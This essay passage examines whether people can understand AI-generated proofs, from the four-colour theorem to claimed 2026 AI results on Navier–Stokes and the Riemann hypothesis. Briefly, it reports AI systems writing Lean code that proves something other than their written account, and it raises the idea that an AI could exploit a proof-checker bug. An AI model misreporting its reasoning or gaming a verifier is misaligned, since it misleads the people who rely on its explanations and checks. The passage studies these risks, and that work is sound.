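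Nobody knows whether the classification of finite simple groups has a short proof. Testa (2026), in *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, observes that broad principles organise much of the existing proof, but that its final stages often come down to arguments about particular cases that are of little use elsewhere. This makes it harder to replace many arguments with one lemma. In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (2026), Testa adds that finding the right lemmas and abstractions is still more of an art than an automated process. But it may be too early to conclude that the proof cannot be shortened. Mathematicians closed its last known large gap only in 2004, and Newman's short proof of the prime number theorem came 84 years after the theorem was first proved.

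### Whether past mathematics is a fair sample

The history of calculus is strong evidence that how hard an idea was to find is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Leibniz's article on calculus puzzled Jakob Bernoulli, but teenagers with no better brains than his now pass exams in the subject with the help of better notation, better textbooks and teachers who already understand the material.

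But people found every result in this history. Whoever found a proof, perhaps with colleagues, must have been able to hold enough of it in mind to put it together, so people could manage the steps even before anyone taught them. The record contains no proofs that only a stronger mind could find, so the success of past teaching doesn't show that people could learn those too. Textbooks are also biased toward the mathematics that somebody managed to simplify, and they leave out most of the rest.

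This objection seems right, so we can't simply infer from history that people could follow whatever a superintelligence explained. But the history is still relevant. Place-value notation would make multiplication easier whether a person or a machine had invented it, and the same is true of a good definition or lemma. Humans sometimes took generations to simplify past mathematics. A superintelligence that wanted people to understand could search for simpler explanations much faster, though it might find none for some results.

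Evidence from outside the old sample has begun to appear. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, is too long for any person to check. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that in the same month five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof about the equations of particle physics, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written version. They said this about two weeks after OpenAI announced the result, whereas Jakob Bernoulli was still asking Leibniz to explain a six-page paper three years after Leibniz published it.

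## Proofs that were accepted before anyone understood them, and one that was not accepted

In 1976, two people used a computer to write the first famous proof that nobody could read in full. Mathematicians therefore had fifty years of practice at believing theorems they could not check by hand before AI systems began producing important proofs in 2026.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. To prove it, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, they could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back. Its three neighbours would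 use at most three colours, so a fourth would be free.

Appel and Haken found nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries that they could rule out with more elaborate versions of this argument, and they showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. Ruling out the arrangements took more than a thousand hours of computer time. The other half of the proof, which they did largely by hand, filled over 400 pages of microfiche. Anyone who follows the example with three neighbours understands the method, but the only known reason the whole list works is that the computer ruled out each arrangement.

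The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could accept this result only by changing what they meant by a proof. Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a person could read one through and take it in as a whole. Nobody had surveyed this one, so he thought belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who had proved many theorems in the ordinary way but then began to announce results whose proofs were too long to write out, saying only that he had checked them. Simon's record was so good that "Simon says" became an accepted form of argument on Mars. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was much the same, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

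Paul Teller replied a year later that a proof does not have to be surveyable to be a proof. Surveying, he argued, is how people check that they have one, and a computer gives them another way to check. He seems right as far as believing a theorem is concerned, especially since surveyable proofs can be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the mistake. But Tymoczko had noticed a real loss. Reading a proof usually gives people both a reason to believe the theorem and some idea of why it is true, and the computer gave them only a reason to believe it.

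Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes how confidence in the four color theorem grew gradually and became almost universal after mathematicians produced a simpler proof, which still needed a computer. That proof, from the 1990s, uses 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier put the whole argument through a proof checker, which removed most of the remaining doubt. Nobody has yet found a version that a person could check unaided.

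### A proof of 200 terabytes

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825.

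The first half of this result has a certificate, a list of colours for 7,824 numbers. A patient person could check it by hand, because there are fewer than 10,000 triples to test. The second half required excluding more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. Symmetries and other shortcuts reduced these to just under a trillion cases, which 800 processors worked through in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. A mathematician reading one page an hour during working hours would need about 33 million years to read it.

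It is easy to see how a particular colouring can fail at 7,825, which forms one triple with 625 and 7,800 and another with 5,180 and 5,865. If 625 and 7,800 are both red and 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, 7,825 can be neither colour. The proof establishes that every colouring fails in this sort of way, but it doesn't explain why this first happens at 7,825 rather than at 5,000 or 50,000.

Every step here is elementary, so there is no difficult idea to learn, and better writing would not help. A superintelligence might find a short reason that people have missed. But there may not be one, in which case the superintelligence would be in the same position as we are.

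### The abc conjecture

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers, about 500 pages in total, that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 11, 3 and 5, and their product is 330, much larger than 15. For 3 + 125 = 128, they are 3, 5 and 2, and the product is only 30. The conjecture is that sums like the second are rare, in the sense that for any power greater than 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

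Specialists can easily understand this claim, but Mochizuki's argument uses a theory of his own that few of them could follow. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German experts in related areas, spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. They left convinced that the proof fails at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The argument there compares quantities measured in several separate copies of the real numbers, which requires a rule for matching the copies. Scholze and Stix argued that any consistent rule introduces scaling factors, and that once these are included the inequality gives no information. The alleged mistake is like comparing prices in several currencies without exchange rates.

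Mochizuki answered that they had merged copies that his theory has to keep apart. They replied, in effect, that keeping the copies apart would not change the calculation. A journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki published the papers in 2021. A small group of mathematicians say they understand and accept the proof, but most number theorists do not accept it.

This case is a reason not to rely on explanation alone. Mochizuki explained his argument in person to two of the people best able to follow it, and they still disagreed with him about whether one step was an argument at all. A profound idea and a mistake can look alike to everyone else, so if a superintelligence produced only a text like Mochizuki's, people might be unable to tell which they had.

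A formal proof would help, and in 2025 Mochizuki began to promote translating his theory into Lean. Whoever does so must write down exactly how the copies match up, which is the point in dispute. If Lean's kernel then accepted the corollary, Scholze would have excellent reason to believe it even if he still found the theory baffling. If repeated attempts got stuck at that step, that would support his objection.

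### The unit-distance conjecture

Mathematicians could read the first important AI proof. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with well-chosen spacing gives many such pairs. If one unit is √5 times the spacing, each point away from the edge has eight partners, each a chess knight's move away, because 5 = 1² + 2². If one unit is √65 times the spacing, it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Larger grids can use numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, but the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

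On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do. The company described them as "an infinite family of examples that yield a polynomial improvement", as quoted by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. This means that the average number of partners grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The model found the arrangements using algebraic number theory, a subject far from plane geometry.

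Experts called the method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, worked through the argument and wrote their own account of it. Quanta Magazine reported that people had substantially improved the result within weeks.

That improvement is better evidence of understanding than any praise, because people who improve a result so quickly have usually grasped why it works. Mathematicians as a group seem to have reached all five levels of following, from understanding the claim to using the ideas on new problems. But people had already developed the number theory that the model used, so specialists only had to learn a new combination of familiar ideas.

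In July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old. The conjecture concerns polynomial rules for moving points. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) leaves all areas unchanged, and the rule that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial rule stretches every small region by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial rule undoes it. A proposed counterexample can be confirmed with only algebra, though possibly a lot of it. One calculates the rule's stretching factor and finds two different points that the rule sends to the same place.

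The algebra doesn't show where the exception came from. Alberto reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had a long exchange with an OpenAI model to work this out, and thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found its example by brute force. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained to Fortune (2026) how a correct calculation differs from the kind of understanding Tao was looking for. If someone tells him that 131 × 137 is four million, he knows without calculating that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. For him, understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could rebuild it from the idea behind it.

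### More zeros on the line

The zeta function, which carries information about the primes, is zero at infinitely many points in a certain vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them lie on the strip's centre line. Before August 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent do. Anthropic then announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this figure to 67.2 percent.

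A staff member who is not a mathematician had told Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. They arrived at the new bound as a by-product.

Anthropic describes the main idea in a few sentences. Claude set up a quadratic form in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then used the form's first and second moments, roughly a sum and a sum of squares, to limit how many parts of each kind there can be. A simple example shows how such totals can restrict signs. If some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive. If only four were positive, those four would have to add up to at least 10, so their squares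 would add up to at least 25. With fewer positive numbers, the squares would add up to even more.

Claude built the proof from human work, combining a series of recent papers by number theorists with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a shorter account for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Goldston co-wrote some of the work it builds on. There is also a Lean version of the proof.

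So specialists checked the argument and seem to have understood why it works, although most of the evidence for this comes from the company that made the model. The first version of the paper was evidently harder to read than necessary, because on 13 August Anthropic replaced it with one that Claude had revised to make the proof clearer. In this case an AI system could improve its own explanation when somebody wanted a better one.

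### A Navier–Stokes proof that experts believed but could not learn from

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, treating a fluid as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

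On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and a Lean proof showing that a fluid's speed can grow without limit, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The paper describes a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. The total energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. About 10,000 AI agents worked together, exchanging 2.7 million messages, and found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

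Specialists soon believed the theorem. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code had compiled and mathematicians seemed to agree on this basis that the result was correct. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* also quotes James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, who said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called the paper terribly written. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey covering public records up to 20 October, still calls the result a "proposed resolution".

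Gómez-Serrano complained that readers could not tell which parts were important, which were routine and how one idea led to another. Length was a lesser problem, since someone who reads one page an hour could get through 166 pages in about a month of working days. A good author can supply the missing guidance without changing the mathematics, and Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

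The history of the problem also suggests that the central ideas are within human reach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces them to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They built a flow from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, that together produce infinite speed. By 2023 they had made this work for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, using an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining difficulty was arranging the layers so that the total force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

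Buckmaster had the same trouble with his own AI-assisted work. In a public statement that Quanta Magazine quotes, he wrote that the first proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". He also apologised for one of the papers the pair released, calling it AI slop. They had planned to write it up properly but published early when they learned that OpenAI was working on the subject. Even so, he told NPR that the introduction contained all the key ideas, so someone who understood the argument could evidently extract them from a badly written text, given time.

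Lean may have made the rush worse. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that others could follow. Authors have much less reason to write clearly when a program's check, rather than the paper itself, can convince readers that a theorem is true.

### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

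Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a paper's argument can be wrong even if Lean accepts the proof published with it. One of their examples is the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which relied on factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

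They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found two places where the code proves something different. The first is an estimate of how smooth the solution of a certain equation is. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of the solution requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the function one starts with. The Lean code requires m + 5, so it proves a weaker statement.

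Both proofs split the functions into waves of different frequencies, k, and bound the size of each wave. The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves.

1. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of the starting function limits a wave's size to about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Solving the equation can multiply that size by up to about k.
3. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies it by about kᵐ.
4. The result is at most about 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k is roughly proportional to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k² over all k, which is finite.

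With m + 5 derivatives, the limit in the last step is 1/k⁴, which is smaller than it needs to be, so the paper's estimate looks correct. But readers have to work this out themselves, because the kernel has checked only the weaker version.

The second, deeper mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by using one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean proof of this step also uses a measure of how quickly the difference between them changes from place to place, and it derives its bound differently. Bastounis and colleagues explain that one cannot simply convert the Lean version into the paper's version. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

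Mismatches like these are predictable, given how AI systems produce such code. The system takes a theorem already stated in Lean, uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper, so a system that runs into an error in the written argument will succeed by finding a different argument.

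Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than determining whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. This result concerns the worst cases, so we can infer little from it about a particular 166-page paper. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it took just over three minutes to describe each mismatch, but they found that confirming mismatches by hand is slow and delicate. One could avoid many of the problems by stating every lemma in Lean exactly as the paper does and having people compare the statements. The proofs might still differ, but readers could rely on each lemma.

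Lean's check gives people excellent reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper correctly explains why the theorem is true. People might therefore be misled if they rely on Lean for the third level of following, checking the steps, and read the paper only for the explanation. A superintelligence could likewise supply a flawless formal proof with a readable but false account of why it works.

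### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model. News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. The number of separate advances is therefore closer to 370 than to 720. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant.

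Within a day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review*. OpenAI revised 14 more. Lean would have caught the sign error, but by late November only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative had earlier said that about half were published without full verification, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* notes. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field and found that Lean had verified one.

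For many of these results, then, people did not yet have good reason to believe the claim, which is the second level of following. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

The writing varied a great deal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems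 so hard to understand that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. A mathematician with 45 years' experience, writing in Nautilus, judged that most of the 722 papers were not understandable to people and called AI's mathematical writing "quite primitive".

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. Lee's colleague already knew and cared about the problem, so his failure is some evidence that the writing was the cause. But he might also have struggled with a well-written version, and one reader's experience isn't enough to tell.

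Tao told Live Science that poor mathematicians were usually poor mathematical writers too, but that AI had "broken that signal", because a chatbot can make a false proof look convincing. The Navier–Stokes paper shows that a correct theorem can also be terribly written up. Readers therefore have to judge separately whether a proof is correct and whether it is well explained, and nobody had done either for most of the October manuscripts.

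The result that caused the most discussion of this kind concerns the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Very roughly, the conjecture is that certain features of a space defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims to prove a special case. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, discovered in October that this result would spare him many technical difficulties in his own research. He later told the Financial Times, in comments relayed by Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), that he was glad from a purely mathematical point of view that the problem was solved, but did not know whether anybody understood the proof, more than seven weeks after its release. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* adds that mathematicians had not yet verified it.

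Kim could apply the theorem in his own work without reaching the fifth level of following, which requires using the ideas in the proof. An engineer can use a formula for the strength of a beam without knowing its derivation, and Kim could likewise cite the Hodge result without learning anything that would help him prove the next case. If the proof turned out to be wrong, whatever he had built on it would fail too.

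Nobody can yet say whether Kim's difficulty came from bad writing or hard ideas, and asking more people to read the same manuscript won't settle it. A better test is to have a specialist or another AI system rewrite the proof clearly. If Kim's colleagues can learn the new version in a few weeks, the writing was the obstacle. If they are still just as lost after several patient attempts at rewriting it, the ideas are probably hard. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the October results, which would be good places to try this.

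## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026, from code to explanation

In late November mathematicians began this kind of rewriting on a much more famous AI proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. Within two weeks there was a version less than half a percent as long, and several people had started to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Claude is not a superintelligence, and the proof could still be explained better. Even so, this is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether people can follow reasoning that its human co-author could not keep up with.

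### What the hypothesis claims

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeta function's zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part ½. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, considers an equivalent version about counting primes the easiest to understand. If each whole number x above 1 is given a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, the chances for numbers below a million add up to about 78,627. There are actually 78,498 primes below a million, so the error is 129. The hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

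There are 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the error is about 38,000, compared with a square root of a million. Examples like this cannot prove the hypothesis, however many there are, because the error might become too large at some number no computer will ever reach. An AI proof in October had already shown that no zero in the strip is more than 3/8 from the centre line. That limits the error only to roughly the 7/8 power of the number, but Aaronson thinks it had most of the implications for number theory of a full proof.

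### What Alpöge understood of his own proof

Alpöge was well prepared for the problem. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that he studied at Princeton under the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava and worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. In his announcement, Alpöge writes that he had planned since his student days to attempt the hypothesis decades later, and had tried to become familiar with every tool a proof might need. He had two ideas that worked together in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

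Alpöge also writes that he published a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The announcement includes a timeline that Claude compiled. Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine's summary, which "might make zero sense". So he understood the claim and part of why it is true, but he had not checked all the steps.

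Much of what Alpöge could not follow involves automorphic forms on higher-rank groups. Automorphic forms are functions with a lot of symmetry, and many number theorists spend their careers on them. Alpöge admits that he has "little mastery" of this part of the subject, which he blames on youthful stubbornness. So at least part of his difficulty was that he hadn't learned something other people know. Mathematicians often have this problem when a proof crosses several fields, and it isn't evidence that Claude used concepts that people cannot form.

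Alpöge's announcement is almost the only evidence of how he and Claude divided the work, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in the same week. Alpöge anticipated a cynical reading of the timing and said it was false. Nobody has to rely on his word to decide whether the theorem is true.

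### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions that people should ask about any Lean proof from an AI system. Torres lists them, and answering each one rules out a different way of being fooled.

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Someone could prove a weaker statement and call it the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used the statement that was already in Mathlib, which is only a few lines long, so people can compare it with a textbook.
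2. Does the code compile? If a step is missing or doesn't follow from earlier ones, Lean normally reports an error.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? An author could change a key definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the hypothesis itself as an axiom.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? If the kernel accepts a false step, everything after it is worthless.

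The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in the proof's favour in a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. They checked an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not run. They used several checkers besides Lean's own kernel. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

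Individual mathematicians repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled at the University of Waterloo and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, then accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that those theorems rely on. Michael Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, which makes them less independent. But he published his scripts, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT reached the same result on his own machines. Sutherland's runs took about 28 minutes for nanoda and just over three minutes for con-leche (HeadTopics, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, 2026).

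Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs of 0 = 1 before, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug, though he saw no sign of that here. He also noted that people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but none yet that had one. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. For an error to get past all of them, each would need a flaw that this proof happens to exploit. People therefore have excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, and having such reason is the second level of following, but none of these checks required anybody to read the argument.

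### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original code has 17,374,215 lines, about seven times as many as Mathlib. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, only one of its files contained any comments. Volunteers quickly started a project to map the proof and shorten it. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Mathlib. When the volunteers automatically removed everything the final theorems never use, the code shrank by at most about 8 percent, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

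On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published two much shorter versions made with colleagues and Claude. One has about 300,000 lines of code, with documentation for readers. The other has about 76,000 lines and is meant to be as short as possible. Sernau described his method only briefly. The original nested definitions and lemmas inside one another across many files. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and then organized the result into definitions and lemmas again. This exposed redundancies between files that the volunteers' tools could not remove. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

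Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, with people mainly giving directions, so the developer was simplifying its own product. But Rubinstein reported on 26 November that the compact version had passed all his checks, including one that its five main theorems are exactly the intended ones. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented computer, whereas an ordinary machine with Mathlib already installed can build the compact version in one or two. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a formal proof is being shortened, a program can confirm after every change that it is still valid. Mathematicians who simplify a written proof have to find their own mistakes.

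At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need about 24 years to read the original proof, five months to read the 300,000-line version and a little over five weeks to read the compact one. These figures overstate how manageable the proof became in five days, because ten seconds is enough to look at a line of Lean but often far too little to work out what it does. One line may rearrange an equation, while the next applies a theorem that takes a university course to learn. The compact version also packs more into each line, so the 300,000-line version may well be faster to learn from. A specialist could read the original in less than 24 years by skipping the established theory. The 6.6 percent that contains the final argument would take about a year and seven months at the same pace.

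The 250,000 pages that Alpöge gave in a footnote as the length of a written version is an even more misleading number. On 23 November he said it was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his explanation that he could not produce anything readable anyway, so he "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", meaning that he deliberately made the text as long as possible. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Neither number indicates how long a sensible explanation would be. ITHome nevertheless used the 250,000-page figure to estimate that the compact proof corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, and MeteoWeb was still reporting that figure as fact in December. Alpöge also conceded that his Lean code was "full of garbage" and that much of it might be unnecessary.

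### The first written explanations

Rubinstein published a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with the AI tools Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function, while Alpöge's theorems also include the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers can therefore see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from those statements, but not why the statements are true.

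More explanations followed within days. Rubinstein also published a 15-step account of the basic argument, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a 1,155-page explanation, and the rh-lean-roadmap project produced one of 1,687 pages. Both of these longer texts try to reconstruct the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language and link it to the Lean code. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent person has fully reviewed either text.

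The long explanations could therefore differ from the Lean code in the way OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did. Torres observes that Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note. MeteoWeb reports that she wrote it with help from ChatGPT and drew on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. She uses only results that mathematicians knew before 20 November. The note proves that an inequality about primes implies the Riemann hypothesis, but relies on the Lean code for the proof of the inequality.

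### The argument in outline

These accounts give a rough picture of the argument, which uses the von Mangoldt function. This function gives a number the weight ln p if it is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. So 7 and 49 both have weight ln 7, and 10 has weight 0. The sum of these weights up to n stays close to n. Each zero of the zeta function in the strip adds a wave to the difference between the sum and n, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster its wave grows. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave that grows like n⁰·⁶. At n = 10²⁰, this is 10¹², a hundred times √n.

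Because a wave goes up as well as down, we can exclude zeros off the line by proving only that a suitable sum never rises too high.

Holtz's sum records only "inert" primes, which stay prime in a certain larger number system. For example, if one allows i, the square root of −1, then 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), but 3 and 7 still cannot be factored, so they are inert. She evaluates the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which for large j is roughly the distance to the next fourth power. Each value therefore represents the numbers she skips. If the total stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a single zero off the line would eventually push the total above that limit.

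Somebody still has to prove that the total stays below the limit. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. Ordinary whole numbers illustrate how, under a size limit, requiring more divisibility allows fewer primes. Suppose a positive whole number below a million is divisible by every prime on some list. The list can contain at most seven primes, because the eight smallest primes multiply to 9,699,690. If the number is also divisible by the square of every prime on the list, there can be at most four, because the primes must multiply to less than 1,000.

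Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations. Modulo 13, for instance, the equation y² = x³ + x has 19 solutions, six more than 13. Under the counterpart, the difference can be at most 2√13, or about 7.2. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. The polynomial (x − 3)², for example, is zero twice over at 3 because its slope is also zero there. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

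This is hard to imitate with primes because a whole number has no slope. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one automorphic form into another. Each lift serves roughly the same purpose as one more repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, which he expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million.

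A number theorist who reads this outline learns what kind of argument the proof uses and where the square root might come from. But the written accounts are weakest on the hardest part, which is showing that a chain of this length provides enough divisibility. Holtz leaves this step to the Lean proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces it to statements that nobody has yet proved in readable form.

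### How much people understand so far

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a new Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were. He ranked a claimed proof about the Euler equations as the most digested because people could read it. A readable but incomplete Navier–Stokes proof came second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

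Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about digestion, which for him includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao's hope that a theorem will eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Sernau's shorter versions are a start by that standard, but they are still code.

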